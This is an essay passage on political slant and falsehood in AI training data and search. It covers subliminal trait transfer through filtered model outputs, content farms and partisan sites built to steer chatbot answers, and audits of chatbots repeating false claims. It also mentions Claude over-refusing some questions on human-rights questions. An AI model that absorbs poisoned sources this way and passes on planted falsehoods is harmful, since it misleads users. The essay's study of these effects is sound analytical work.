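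In one such request, described by the Columbia Journalism Review, Grok proposed on 31 January 2026 adding to Musk's entry that the Jeffrey Epstein files had never mentioned Musk, although files released the day before mentioned him several times. Nobody has measured whether these loops strengthen Grokipedia's lean, but an error in one of Grok's answers can come back through them as a source.

### Traits that survive filtering

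Checking the rewritten text and deleting any passage that shows a slant can fail to solve the problem, as Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the fine-tuning.

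The effect also appeared when the tendency was harmful, and when the teacher produced code or written reasoning instead of numbers. It disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models, so the numbers evidently didn't encode the tendency in a form that any model could learn.

The mathematics shows why a shared starting point matters. Let the teacher and the student begin with the same parameters, and let the teacher acquire its trait through a small change *d* in them. For any given input, let the matrix *J* describe how much the output changes with each parameter. The teacher's output then changes by approximately *Jd*. A student that trains to match this output, with squared error as its loss, takes a step proportional to *J*ᵀ*Jd*. To see whether the step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by *d*:

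*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so for small steps the student never moves away from the teacher and generally moves towards it, whatever the input is about. If the student begins with different parameters, its *J* is different too, and the result no longer holds.

Cloud and colleagues didn't test political leanings, but the argument doesn't depend on the trait. The risk is greatest when a company has a chatbot write example answers for another version of the same model. It should be much smaller for Musk's plan if xAI trains the new model from scratch, because that model would begin with different parameters. The new model would still learn the visible slant in the rewritten text through ordinary next-word prediction.

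### Better rewriters and opposed ones

Defenders of rewriting can reply that Grokipedia is one company's first attempt, by a model whose owner has strong political views. A better model with better instructions might produce less slant. xAI's revision gives little support for this so far. The company appears to have rewritten articles en masse in March 2026, and Vlahos and colleagues found that the articles in their sample shrank from about 15,500 words to 6,500 between versions. Koch and Posztos measured almost the same shift for the same politicians before and after the rewrite (0.126 and then 0.125 for Republicans). But nobody outside xAI knows whether the company was trying to reduce the slant, so this is weak evidence about what a determined attempt could achieve.

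The judges' ratings are more encouraging, because Grok recognised some bias in articles it had written. A model can therefore notice a slant in its own writing. A developer could have a model check each rewritten document against the original and reject any unnecessary change. Using a different company's model for the check would also help catch bias that one judge might miss, since Claude and DeepSeek differ so much in strictness.

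Developers could also use several rewriters with opposed leans. If two models with leans *b*₁ and *b*₂ each rewrite a document and the developer keeps both versions, the rewriters' average contribution is *k*(*b*₁ + *b*₂)/2. This is zero for leans of −0.3 and +0.3, but leans of −0.3 and −0.1 contribute as much as a single model with a lean of −0.2. Models with opposed leans are hard to find, since even Gab's Arya leaned left. Developers could instead instruct one model to write as a partisan of each side, as Phan and colleagues did, though not every model makes the two versions differ enough.

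Models with opposed political leans could also work on a single text, as Wikipedia's politically mixed teams do. The developer would accept a change only if both models approved it. If each model wrongly approved one slanted change in five, and their mistakes were independent, only one slanted change in twenty-five would get through. Models trained on much the same web pages will share some of their mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. Opposed leans also do nothing about invented facts, so if two rewriters each add a false award to a biography, both awards will stay in the text.

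Researchers could test these ideas without rewriting an entire training corpus. Triedman and Mantzarlis have published nearly all of Grokipedia's first version. A team could continue pretraining three copies of one base model, the first on Wikipedia's articles, the second on Grok's versions of them, and the third on versions rewritten jointly by two models with opposing leans. Comparing the copies' answers would show how much of a rewriter's lean, and how many of its errors, a model picks up from the text.

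## Whether more perspectives make answers more truthful

Adding sources to a corpus makes a model's answers more accurate only if the sources contain different mistakes, just as two rewriters can catch each other's mistakes only if they make different ones.

### How errors cancel

Suppose there are two versions of each disputed fact, three newspapers each print the correct one 70 percent of the time, and a reader believes the version that most of them print. If the papers make their mistakes independently, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. The reader is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time. If two of the papers copy the third, the reader is right 70 percent of the time, the same as with only one paper.

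The French mathematician Condorcet published this argument in 1785, with voters in place of newspapers. With five independent papers, the majority would be right 83.7 percent of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the number of papers grows. But if each paper is wrong more often than right, the majority is even less accurate than a single paper. When three independent papers are each right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 35.2 percent of the time.

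Most real sources are neither fully independent nor exact copies. If the errors of every two sources have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* equally reliable sources is about as precise as the average of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten sources are worth 3.6 independent ones and a thousand are worth just under five. No number of further sources can take the total above five, so a developer gains more from one source that errs differently than from hundreds that err alike.

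The reader in this example counts votes, which next-word prediction doesn't do. A model that matches its corpus gives the correct version 70 percent of the time on average, by the mixture formula, no matter how independent the papers are. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that a model can't outperform the best expert it learned from by reproducing the experts' mixture of answers. It can outperform that expert by favouring the likelier answers, which amounts to taking a majority vote among the experts.

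Developers control this with a setting called temperature. A temperature of *τ* raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two of the three papers print the correct version, the model gives it 67 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 80 percent at 0.5 and almost 100 percent near zero. A low temperature therefore removes most errors that only a minority of sources make, but if most sources share an error, the model repeats it almost every time.

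The correct version of a fact can be the most common without appearing in most documents. This happens if 40 percent of documents state the fact correctly and six different mistakes appear in 10 percent each. But if the other 60 percent all repeat one mistake, that mistake is the most common version, and the model picks it.

### When balance lowers accuracy

Balancing a corpus politically can make it either more accurate or less accurate. Suppose one group of sources supplies 75 percent of the documents on a topic and states a certain fact correctly with probability 0.9, while the other group supplies 25 percent and is right with probability 0.4. A model that matches this corpus is right with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.775. If the developer gives the groups equal shares, the probability falls to 0.65.

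If the groups' accuracies are swapped, the correct rate is 0.525 with the unbalanced corpus and 0.65 with equal shares. In general, moving a share *δ* of the corpus from one group to another changes the correct rate by *δ* times the difference between the groups' accuracies. Here a quarter of the corpus moves and the accuracies differ by 0.5, so the rate rises or falls by 0.125, depending on which group is more accurate.

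A developer who has no idea which group is more accurate gains nothing on average from balancing. If both cases are equally likely, the unbalanced corpus has an average rate of (0.775 + 0.525)/2 = 0.65, the same as the balanced corpus. Balancing does protect against the worse outcome, which a cautious developer may want.

For a chatbot that always gives the most common answer, changing the groups' shares matters only if it moves the correct answer's share across 50 percent. None of the mixtures above does so. But if the smaller group is right only 5 percent of the time, giving the groups equal shares cuts the correct answer's share from 69 to 47.5 percent, and the chatbot switches to the falsehood. If the larger group is right 20 percent of the time and the smaller one 95 percent, equal shares raise the correct answer's share from 39 to 57.5 percent, and the chatbot switches to the truth.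 A developer can't tell which of these cases applies from the political balance of a corpus.

### Models trained on right and wrong solutions

These calculations assume that training only reproduces frequencies. If training favoured true statements over equally common false ones, adding unreliable sources would be less risky. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether it does, using mathematics because a program can check every answer.

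Krestnikov generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, and trained small models from scratch on two worked solutions to each, one right and one wrong. In one corpus the errors were random. A solution might simplify 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 11 instead of 2*x* + 15, and the next would contain a different kind of error. In the other corpus the errors were coherent, following one false rule for each type of problem, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*.

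The obvious test is to show a model the right solution and one wrong solution and check which gets more probability. The largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, gave the right solution more probability on 87.4 percent of problems with random errors. But a model with no preference for the truth could also pass this test. If it gave half its probability to the right solution and spread the other half over a dozen possible mistakes, each mistake would get much less probability than the right solution.

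Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced, 12 per problem on average, and calculated

*P*(correct)/(*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(false)).

A model that only reproduces frequencies scores exactly 50 percent on this measure. The table shows the results alongside those from the less strict comparison against the single error in the corpus.

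| Parameters | Random errors, all possible errors | Random errors, only the one in the corpus | Coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% |

A model with 86 million parameters gave correct solutions 59.0 percent of the probability against random errors, and 59.4 percent with a second corpus from a different generator. Training seems to favour the truth over scattered mistakes, by about nine points above an even split.

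The scores below 50 percent in the same column don't mean that smaller models favoured errors, because small models also assign probability to solutions that never occurred in training. When Krestnikov trained a model with 3.5 million parameters on related problems without any errors, it gave the right solutions only 64.1 percent on a similar measure, while the model with 86 million parameters gave them 99.7 percent.

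Right solutions had no advantage over coherent errors at any model size. The models scored slightly below 50 percent because the false rules made solutions a little shorter, and models tend to give shorter texts more probability. On problems where both solutions were equally long, the largest model scored 49.3 percent. The models were also worse at solving new problems after training with coherent errors. The largest got 35.5 percent right, compared with 52.8 percent after training with random errors.

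Krestnikov repeated the comparison using models with a newer design and 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, testing them on problems they hadn't seen in training. The models favored the correct solution 54.5 to 56.8 percent of the time against random errors and 49.3 to 50.7 percent of the time against coherent ones. Larger models were no better at rejecting a false rule. However, even the largest was far smaller than a commercial chatbot, and Krestnikov trained only two copies of each of the three largest models.

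Frequency strongly affected whether the model preferred coherent errors. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, the model gave the false solution a higher probability than the right one in 72 percent of pairs. When 80 percent followed it, the figure rose to 90 percent. Frequency had less effect when the errors were random. With four different wrong solutions for every right one, a model that reproduced frequencies would give the right solution 20 percent of the probability, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1 percent.

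In another set of corpora, the wrong answer was the right product plus one of ten fixed numbers, chosen by the last digit of a number in the problem. The models could learn this pattern, and the right solutions' share fell to between 43.1 and 44.7 percent of the total. Krestnikov warns that the models may have been less sure of the arithmetic. In the 474-million model, the right answer still outweighed the wrong answer selected by the pattern, by 65 to 35.

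### What Krestnikov withdrew

The paper's title reflects an explanation that Krestnikov no longer presents as established. Training a model to predict text is mathematically equivalent to compressing the text. A single true rule takes less space to store than a thousand unrelated mistakes, so a model that compresses well might favour the truth. On this account, the more complicated a false system is, the more strongly training should reject it.

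The first version of the paper supported this with an experiment in which several false rules competed. With two false rules instead of one, the models picked the right solution from a pair 79 percent of the time, up from 47 percent. By the stricter measure, the right solutions' share of the probability went from 47.9 to 47.8 percent. The second rule had only split the same probability between two false answers, which made each one easier to beat. A test with a single false rule of increasing complexity failed in the same way.

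Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that the effect appears at every size and that models do worse than chance against coherent errors. Models of every size favored correct solutions over ones with a false rule that changed only the first multiplication. The 86-million-parameter model did so 55.6 percent of the time. Consistency evidently isn't always enough for a falsehood to survive training, though this result remains unexplained.

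### From mathematics to politics

Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models and leaves open what happens in fields with competing bodies of real-world knowledge. Political text differs from these corpora in ways that could make falsehoods easier or harder to reject.

Almost nothing outside the disputed solutions contradicted the false rules in the experiment, but a political falsehood is usually connected to other facts. If Ukraine had shelled its own monastery, the direction of fire, the position of the armies and the reports of people nearby would all have to fit that account, and documents by people with no stake in the dispute may record some of these. One of Krestnikov's variants, which added chained verification, raised the models' success in pairs against a coherent rule, but Krestnikov hasn't measured it by the stricter standard. If verification also helps with political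 claims, then maps, court records and technical reports would protect a model from falsehoods better than another set of opinion columns.

However, the right solutions in the experiment all followed from a few rules, which a model could learn once and apply thousands of times. No rule determines who shelled a particular building, so a model has to learn that fact separately. The nine-point advantage of truth over random error may therefore not exist for isolated facts like this.

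Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose, using 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. One version replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text gave the true paragraph a higher probability in only 45.9 to 48.7 percent of pairs, so the consistent falsehood was at no disadvantage in real text either. The comparison with random substitutions can't be interpreted, because there are too many possible wrong versions to add up.

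This may also be why O'Brien and colleagues' biology papers, which were each falsified separately, did little to mislead their models. Propagandists, by contrast, coordinate their errors, and partisans do too, though less deliberately.

### When opposed partisans correct each other

An outlet that supports a party tends to repeatedly leave out the same kind of embarrassing fact and blame the same opponents, and friendly outlets repeat its version. Anyone who knows the outlet's politics can predict the direction of its mistakes. Where its account is false, the errors are therefore coherent, and adding ten more outlets of the same kind does not cancel them out.

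Several chatbots can make the same error. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a 2026 test that scores accuracy and neutrality separately. In a comparison of childcare costs, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all exaggerated how unusual the United States is, by overstating American costs, understating costs abroad or misreading international statistics. A user who asked all three and trusted the majority would have believed the exaggeration.

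Adding the opposing side is more promising, because partisans have good reason to expose falsehoods that help their opponents. Suppose that each side's documents are right 40 percent of the time about claims that flatter their own side and 95 percent of the time about claims that flatter the other. If a corpus contains only one side's documents, the most common answer is wrong for every claim that flatters that side. With equal shares from both sides, 67.5 percent of the documents are right about each claim, so a chatbot that gives the most common answer is always right. This may explain why Feng and colleagues' combination of partisan classifiers recognised false claims better than the single classifiers did.

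Adding perspectives makes answers more truthful only under three conditions. First, the opponents have to be right about a claim more often than its partisans are wrong. If one side is right about its favourite claim 5 percent of the time and the other side is right about it 90 percent of the time, the correct answer makes up 47.5 percent of the statements in an equal mix, which is less than half. Second, the opponents have to discuss the claim, and they often ignore it. Third, the two sides have to make different errors, because a mistake that both repeat stays in the corpus however evenly the developer balances it.

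Opposite exaggerations don't average out either. Suppose a bill will cost $100 billion, but its supporters write $60 billion and its opponents write $140 billion. A sensible reader who sees both figures might guess something in between, but a model trained on equal numbers of each learns to write "60" half of the time and "140" the other half, and may never write the correct number. The training data also needs a budget office's estimate, which neither party's supporters will supply.

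### False balance in the news

Journalists have learned that giving opposing views equal space can mislead readers. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to the warming and the view that natural variation alone explains it. Climate scientists overwhelmingly held the first view. The articles could mislead readers without stating anything false, because people had expressed both views.

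Later experiments showed that readers draw the wrong conclusion from this kind of coverage. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke (2013) gave people articles about the supposed link between vaccines and autism. Those who read claims for and against the link were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think that experts disagreed, than those who read only the evidence against it. Derek Koehler (2016) told participants exactly how many economists on a panel took each side of a question. When he added one comment from each side, participants distinguished less clearly between questions on which the economists nearly all agreed and questions that divided them, even though they still had the correct numbers.

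A chatbot can mislead its users in the same way by giving one paragraph to each side, even if it adds that most experts support the first. Text balanced this way can also mislead a model trained on it. Maxwell Boykoff found that American newspapers had largely abandoned this kind of balance on climate change by 2006, but their older articles remain in the archives that developers collect. A developer who reweights a corpus to give both positions on a settled question equal shares repeats the newspapers' mistake on a far larger scale. These objections do not apply to equal shares on questions of value.

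### Publishing in bulk

Models learn from how often a claim appears, so people can try to influence them by repeating it. In 2024, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested chatbots on false stories from a network of sites posing as American local newspapers. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow, had created the stories. According to Sadeghi (2024), the chatbots repeated them 32 percent of the time and cited his sites as reliable sources. McKenzie Sadeghi, who carried out the audit, told the columnist Oppenheimer that content farms now aim to influence what chatbots write by creating a "critical mass" of false information.

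Under the correlation formula, a thousand sites run by one publisher have a correlation close to 1, so they are equivalent to about one source, but a program that counts documents counts them as a thousand. Deleting exact duplicates would once have exposed many such networks, but a language model can now reword each story at almost no cost. Krestnikov points out that coordinated errors would get past filters that rely on diversity.

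NewsGuard's regular audits suggest that chatbots for a time became more likely to repeat false claims. *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (NewsGuard, 2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the news 35 percent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero.

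Answering every question accounts for about half of the increase. In 2024, the chatbots repeated falsehoods in 18 of every 69 answers, or 26 percent. At that rate, answering everything would have raised the share of questions that drew a falsehood from 18 to 26 percent. The remaining nine points came from worse answers. This calculation assumes that the questions the chatbots used to decline were no harder than the rest.

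NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that eleven chatbots repeated false claims a little more than 28 percent of the time in January 2026. The test used only ten claims, all false stories already spreading online, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots get ordinary questions about the news wrong.

More recent evidence is more favorable to chatbots. In a test of foreign propaganda that NPR ran with NewsGuard in 2026, chatbots failed less often than the first page of search results, even though they generally cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. A chatbot can therefore cite an unreliable site without adopting its claim. Publishing a falsehood in large volumes doesn't guarantee that chatbots will repeat it, at least when many reliable outlets have already contradicted it.

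### Searching at answer time

Most leading chatbots now search the web before answering questions about current events. The chatbot writes one or more search queries, a search engine returns pages, and the chatbot answers with the text of those pages in its prompt. Searching is another way of giving a model many sources, and it raises the same questions as training data does about whether those sources are balanced and independent.

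Sixteen articles are a tiny fraction of a corpus of hundreds of millions of documents, but if a search returns five pages and two of them come from the same small site, that site supplies 40 percent of the text in front of the model. Correcting the corpus doesn't protect against this, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models. TIME reports that chatbots became more likely to repeat false news as they gained the ability to search. The French company Mistral, whose chatbot repeated falsehoods 37 percent of the time in both 2024 and 2025, said that its problems affected assistants with and without web search, according to Euronews (2025).

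In September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in *Politico* of how chatbots use partisan sites styled as local news. American journalists call such sites "pink slime". Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that NewsGuard gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and collected 168 answers. Of these, 48.2 percent cited at least one such site, and in 7.7 percent a partisan site was the only source named in the answer itself.

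| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

The percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, so a single answer would change a chatbot's percentage by about four points, and only the larger gaps in the table are informative. NewsGuard also chose its prompts with these sites in mind, and it sells a browser extension that shows source ratings inside chatbots. The audit measured citations, so it doesn't show how many of the answers were false.

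Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often in that period, which may explain much of the gap. The two figures add up to exactly 48.2 percent, which implies that no answer cited partisan sites from both sides. An answer that cited both might have used each side to correct the other's errors.

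Only one of the 168 answers identified a cited site as partisan, and the sites' names don't make this clear. The Alaska Independent belongs to American Independent Media and The Alaska Navigator to the Republican-aligned group One Nation, while the Juneau Independent is a real local newspaper with no connection to The Alaska Independent. A chatbot with labels for its sources could at least have passed them on to the reader.

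Other tests before the November elections found the same weakness on both sides. ChatGPT recommended Sean McCann, a Michigan Democrat, as the House candidate with the most detailed plan on affordability, and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that the site had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. It was one of ten sites that each promoted one Democrat in a close race. ChatGPT cited at least one of these sites in 19 answers, about half the answers in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026).

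On the right, one man used AI to build the Ballot Brief, a site meant to influence chatbots' answers about the election. Werdmuller (2026) reports in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* that the Washington Post found ChatGPT cited the site in 22 percent of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75 percent. Claude relied at first on voter guides from established nonprofits, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the Post's second round of tests.

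Answers about local races are probably easier to influence than answers about a war because few other sources cover those races. The United States has lost almost two-thirds of its newspaper journalists since 2005, according to AFP's *Phony 'news' portals surpass US newspaper sites, researchers say* (2024). Errors can cancel out only if an independent source has reported the same story, and for many House candidates the search may find only campaign material.

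Developers can change what a search returns without retraining the model, which gives search a major advantage over the corpus. Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites that ChatGPT cited. A developer could also have the chatbot count publishers instead of pages. If a search returns three pages from linked sites praising a candidate's plan and two from separate newspapers questioning it, most of the pages praise the plan, but the praise is outnumbered two to one once the linked sites count as a single publisher.

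Grouping sites this way doesn't require knowing who owns them. The security firm VisionHeight connected the ten House sites to a larger group of 37, although NPR couldn't find out who ran them. A chatbot could treat all 37 as one source, and developers could do the same with copies of a state narrative in a corpus.

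## Who decides what is an error and what is a perspective

Most ways of correcting or balancing a corpus require judgement. Someone who filters or rewrites text has to decide which statements are false, and someone who adds sources has to decide which views to look for and how much of the corpus each should get. A developer who labels sources still chooses the default label, and one who corrects the finished model chooses the raters or writes their instructions. A developer can, however, count 37 linked websites as one source without judging what they publish.

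Decisions about what counts as an error can go out of date. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts claiming that people had made the virus behind Covid-19. It stopped in May, as President Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to investigate further whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory. A developer who had filtered the claim out of a corpus couldn't have reversed the decision as easily, and users who asked the model about the dispute would have learned little.

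### Three standards of neutrality

Suppose a user asks whether their town should add fluoride to its drinking water. Supporters say it prevents tooth decay. Some opponents worry about its effects on children's brains, and others object to treating people without their consent. A few people believe governments use fluoride to keep citizens docile. Evidence can help assess the claims about tooth decay, children's brains and government motives, but it can't settle how much consent matters.

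Wikipedia's policy is to represent significant views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. If, hypothetically, 80 of 100 reliable sources favoured fluoride and 20 opposed it, about four-fifths of the answer would make the case for it. The docility theory would get no space, because Wikipedia leaves out the views of tiny minorities except in articles about those views. The policy works well for the medical claims but less well for consent, because dentists' publications would help set the proportions even though dentists have no special authority to weigh consent against cavities. Someone also has to decide which sources are reliable, and people who disagree about fluoride may end up disagreeing about that instead.

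Equal weight gives each side the same space, which suits the question of consent better. But the result depends on how many sides are counted. With two, the opponents get half of the answer. If the medical objection and the objection about consent count as separate sides, the opponents get two-thirds with no more supporters than before. If the docility theory counts as a fourth side, it gets a quarter. Whoever lists the sides therefore decides whether a fringe view gets no space or far more than its following would justify.

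Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a third standard, called maximum equal approval. People on each side judge whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the best answer has the highest possible approval, with the same percentage approving on every side. Stray presents this as a way to quantify Wikipedia's policy, but the numbers come from the people in the dispute rather than from published sources. The table gives invented survey results for three draft answers about fluoride.

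| Draft answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths of the space for fluoride | 90% | 45% |
| Equal space | 65% | 65% |
| Each side's best case, in its own terms | 80% | 72% |

Only the second draft has equal approval, so a strict reading of the definition selects it. But Stray also describes the method as choosing the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, which favours the third draft, because at least 72 percent of each side accept it. This looser reading seems better to me because more people on both sides approve of the third draft than of the second.

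The treatment of fringe views again depends on who counts as a side. If believers in the docility theory make up 5 percent of the opponents, an answer that leaves them out can still win approval from the other 95 percent. If they count as a separate side, and only 10 percent of them accept any answer that doesn't endorse the theory, strict equality between sides limits every side's approval to 10 percent. But the survey question is only whether an answer includes a view fairly, so some believers might accept a short, accurate description of what they think.

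Stray rejects two simpler standards. The first is accuracy, which isn't enough because a model can deceive people by selecting true facts. The second is training a model never to change anyone's mind, which would teach it to hide good arguments. In a 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues, conversations with chatbots moved people's voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. Stray doesn't count this shift as proof of bias, because it matters whether better arguments or missing information caused it.

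Maximum equal approval needs a separate check of the facts, because both sides may approve of an answer that contains a falsehood neither has noticed. It also applies to answers, not documents, so developers can't use it to decide what to put in a corpus. They could use it as a reward in post-training, by training a reward model on a limited number of surveys. They can apply the other two standards directly to a corpus, by reweighting documents according to their reliability or their political side.

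### Approximate neutrality and documented data

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no standard can achieve full neutrality. A moderate answer is a political position too, and silence helps whichever side is already stronger. The ideal of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance. Models also choose their words partly at random, so even a model that is neutral on average will sometimes give a slanted answer.

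They accept, with the philosopher Joseph Raz, that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. A model can:

- refuse to answer;
- give related information without answering directly;
- present all reasonable views;
- label its answer as biased;
- treat all users and comparable topics alike;
- reflect each user's own views;
- come with a public account of its biases;
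- compete with models that lean in other directions.

Each of the eight approaches has a drawback. Refusals can keep members of a minority from learning their rights, and a model that reflects its users' views may entrench them. Presenting every view can make weak claims look credible. Labels leave the bias in place, and a biased model can still sway people who know it is biased. Some approaches also conflict, since a model can't both give everyone the same answer and reflect each user's views.

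Fisher and colleagues decided in advance that questions about political opinions called for several views, while questions about the rights in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights called for a direct answer. They then tested four models of the time on both. GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3 percent of the political questions and answered 64.6 percent of the rights questions directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 68.8 percent of the rights questions and avoided another 16.7 percent. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-4o also classified the answers, and its classifications agreed with human judgements only 75 percent of the time in a small check.

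Claude was too cautious by the researchers' standard. But eight countries abstained when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and someone from one of those countries might have called Claude's answers the neutral ones. Fisher and colleagues describe their choice of desired answers as subjective.

Ceron and colleagues, who measured the political lean of several corpora, don't recommend balancing them. They consider real neutrality impossible, because giving every opinion an equal chance could extend to defences of Nazism. They want developers to document what a corpus contains, so that others can trace a model's behaviour to its data and hold the developer to account. They suggest that governments could require this.

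Documentation is useful under any standard of neutrality. Someone who wants equal shares and someone who wants proportional ones can both start from the same count. But documentation doesn't change the model's answers, and a person asking about fluoride won't read a report on the corpus first. Documenting political content also requires some of the judgements it was meant to avoid. Ceron and colleagues had to define "left-leaning" before they could count anything, and they put centrist texts in the same category as texts with no political content.

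Fisher and colleagues suggest a shorter document, a "Political Nutrition Label", which would list a model's biases by type, such as economic and social, along with their likely sources. Different countries would need different labels. Fisher and colleagues leave open who should decide what goes on each label.

### When a fair filter removes more from one side

Removing only errors can still affect one political side more than the other. If one side's documents contain more errors, even a perfect filter will remove more from that side.

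*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh et al., 2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users, half of whom had shared a hashtag supporting Donald Trump in October 2020 and half one supporting Biden. By the middle of 2021, Twitter had suspended about 4.4 times as many of the Trump supporters. The Trump supporters had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, so the difference in suspensions may not have been due to political bias.

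Conservatives often distrust professional fact-checkers, so the researchers also used ratings of the sites by politically balanced groups of ordinary people. The difference remained, even when only Republicans did the rating. Seven other datasets, covering 16 countries and the years 2016 to 2023, showed a similar association between conservatism and sharing low-quality news.

The finding shows that unequal suspensions would be likely even if Twitter had treated both sides fairly, but it doesn't prove that Twitter did. The ratings applied to whole websites, so some of the links may have led to accurate articles. What people share also isn't a sample of what developers put in a corpus.

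Even a filter that makes no mistakes can shift the political balance of a corpus if one side's documents make false claims more often. Suppose that out of 1,000 political documents, 640 lean left and 360 lean right, roughly the proportions in OLMo 3's main corpus. Suppose also that 5 percent of the left-leaning documents and 15 percent of the right-leaning ones make false claims. A filter that removes exactly these documents takes out 32 from the left and 54 from the right, which raises the left-leaning share from 64 to 66.5 percent. If the error rates were reversed, the share would fall.

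The corpus has become more accurate but also more lopsided. In this case, correction and inclusion work better together than either does alone. The developer can restore the original proportions by adding 36 accurate right-leaning documents, without making the corpus less accurate. Putting the false documents back would also restore the proportions, but it would undo the correction.

The number of documents removed from each side is therefore also a poor test of whether a filter is biased. A better test would be to have a politically balanced group check the accuracy of a sample of documents, then compare how often the filter removes accurate documents and keeps false ones from each side. A filter that wrongly removes 2 percent of accurate left-leaning documents and 8 percent of accurate right-leaning ones is biased, regardless of how many documents it removes from each side in total.

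### Corrections that both sides accept

Community Notes, a programme on X that began in 2021 as Birdwatch, requires political agreement for a correction. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The programme doesn't ask raters about their politics. It works out their viewpoints from their past ratings, using a model whose basic form is

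predicted rating = *μ* + *i_u* + *i_n* + *f_u* *f_n*.

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i_u* is how generous the rater is, and *f_u* and *f_n* are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is large when rater and note share a viewpoint, so it accounts for approval that comes from political agreement. The remaining term, *i_n*, measures the note's helpfulness across viewpoints. In the published version of the basic model, a note needs an *i_n* of about 0.4.

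Suppose that raters have a viewpoint of either +1 or −1, and that *μ* and *i_u* add up to 0.2. One note gets a rating of 1 from everybody in the first group and 0 from everybody in the second. The formula fits these ratings exactly if *f_n* is 0.5 and *i_n* is 0.3, so X doesn't show the note. Another gets 0.8 from both groups, which gives an *f_n* of 0 and an *i_n* of 0.6, and X shows it. If nine in ten raters belonged to the first group, the first note would have the higher average rating, 0.9 against 0.8, but it would still fail. (The real program also penalises large values, which this example ignores.)

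Corrections fall unequally on the two parties even when users from both sides must accept each one. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation on X's Community Notes*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) found 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats among those that notes marked as misleading. This supports the earlier finding with a different method.

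The method's weakness is that it produces no correction when the sides disagree. Most proposed notes never appear, and a party's supporters may never approve an accurate note about a falsehood they favour. As a filter for a corpus, Community Notes would probably have high precision but low recall. It would catch a fake photograph that no side wants to defend, but miss a false statistic that has become part of a party's programme. It would work well for the docility theory as long as no large political group adopted the theory.

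In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Haiwen Li, Soham De and colleagues (2025) propose using these ratings to train models. An AI would write notes, people with different viewpoints would rate them, and reinforcement learning would reward the notes that both sides find helpful. Human raters would still decide which notes to show. X opened Community Notes to AI writers in July 2025. The proposal covers only notes, but the same reward could be applied to a chatbot's answers to political questions, and it would come close to Stray's standard. A model trained this way might learn to write what raters find agreeable rather than what is true, so it would also need a check on facts.

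### What the United States government requires

Governments have started to set their own standards. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It covers only the models that federal agencies buy. The order describes the government as hesitant to regulate private models but obliged not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

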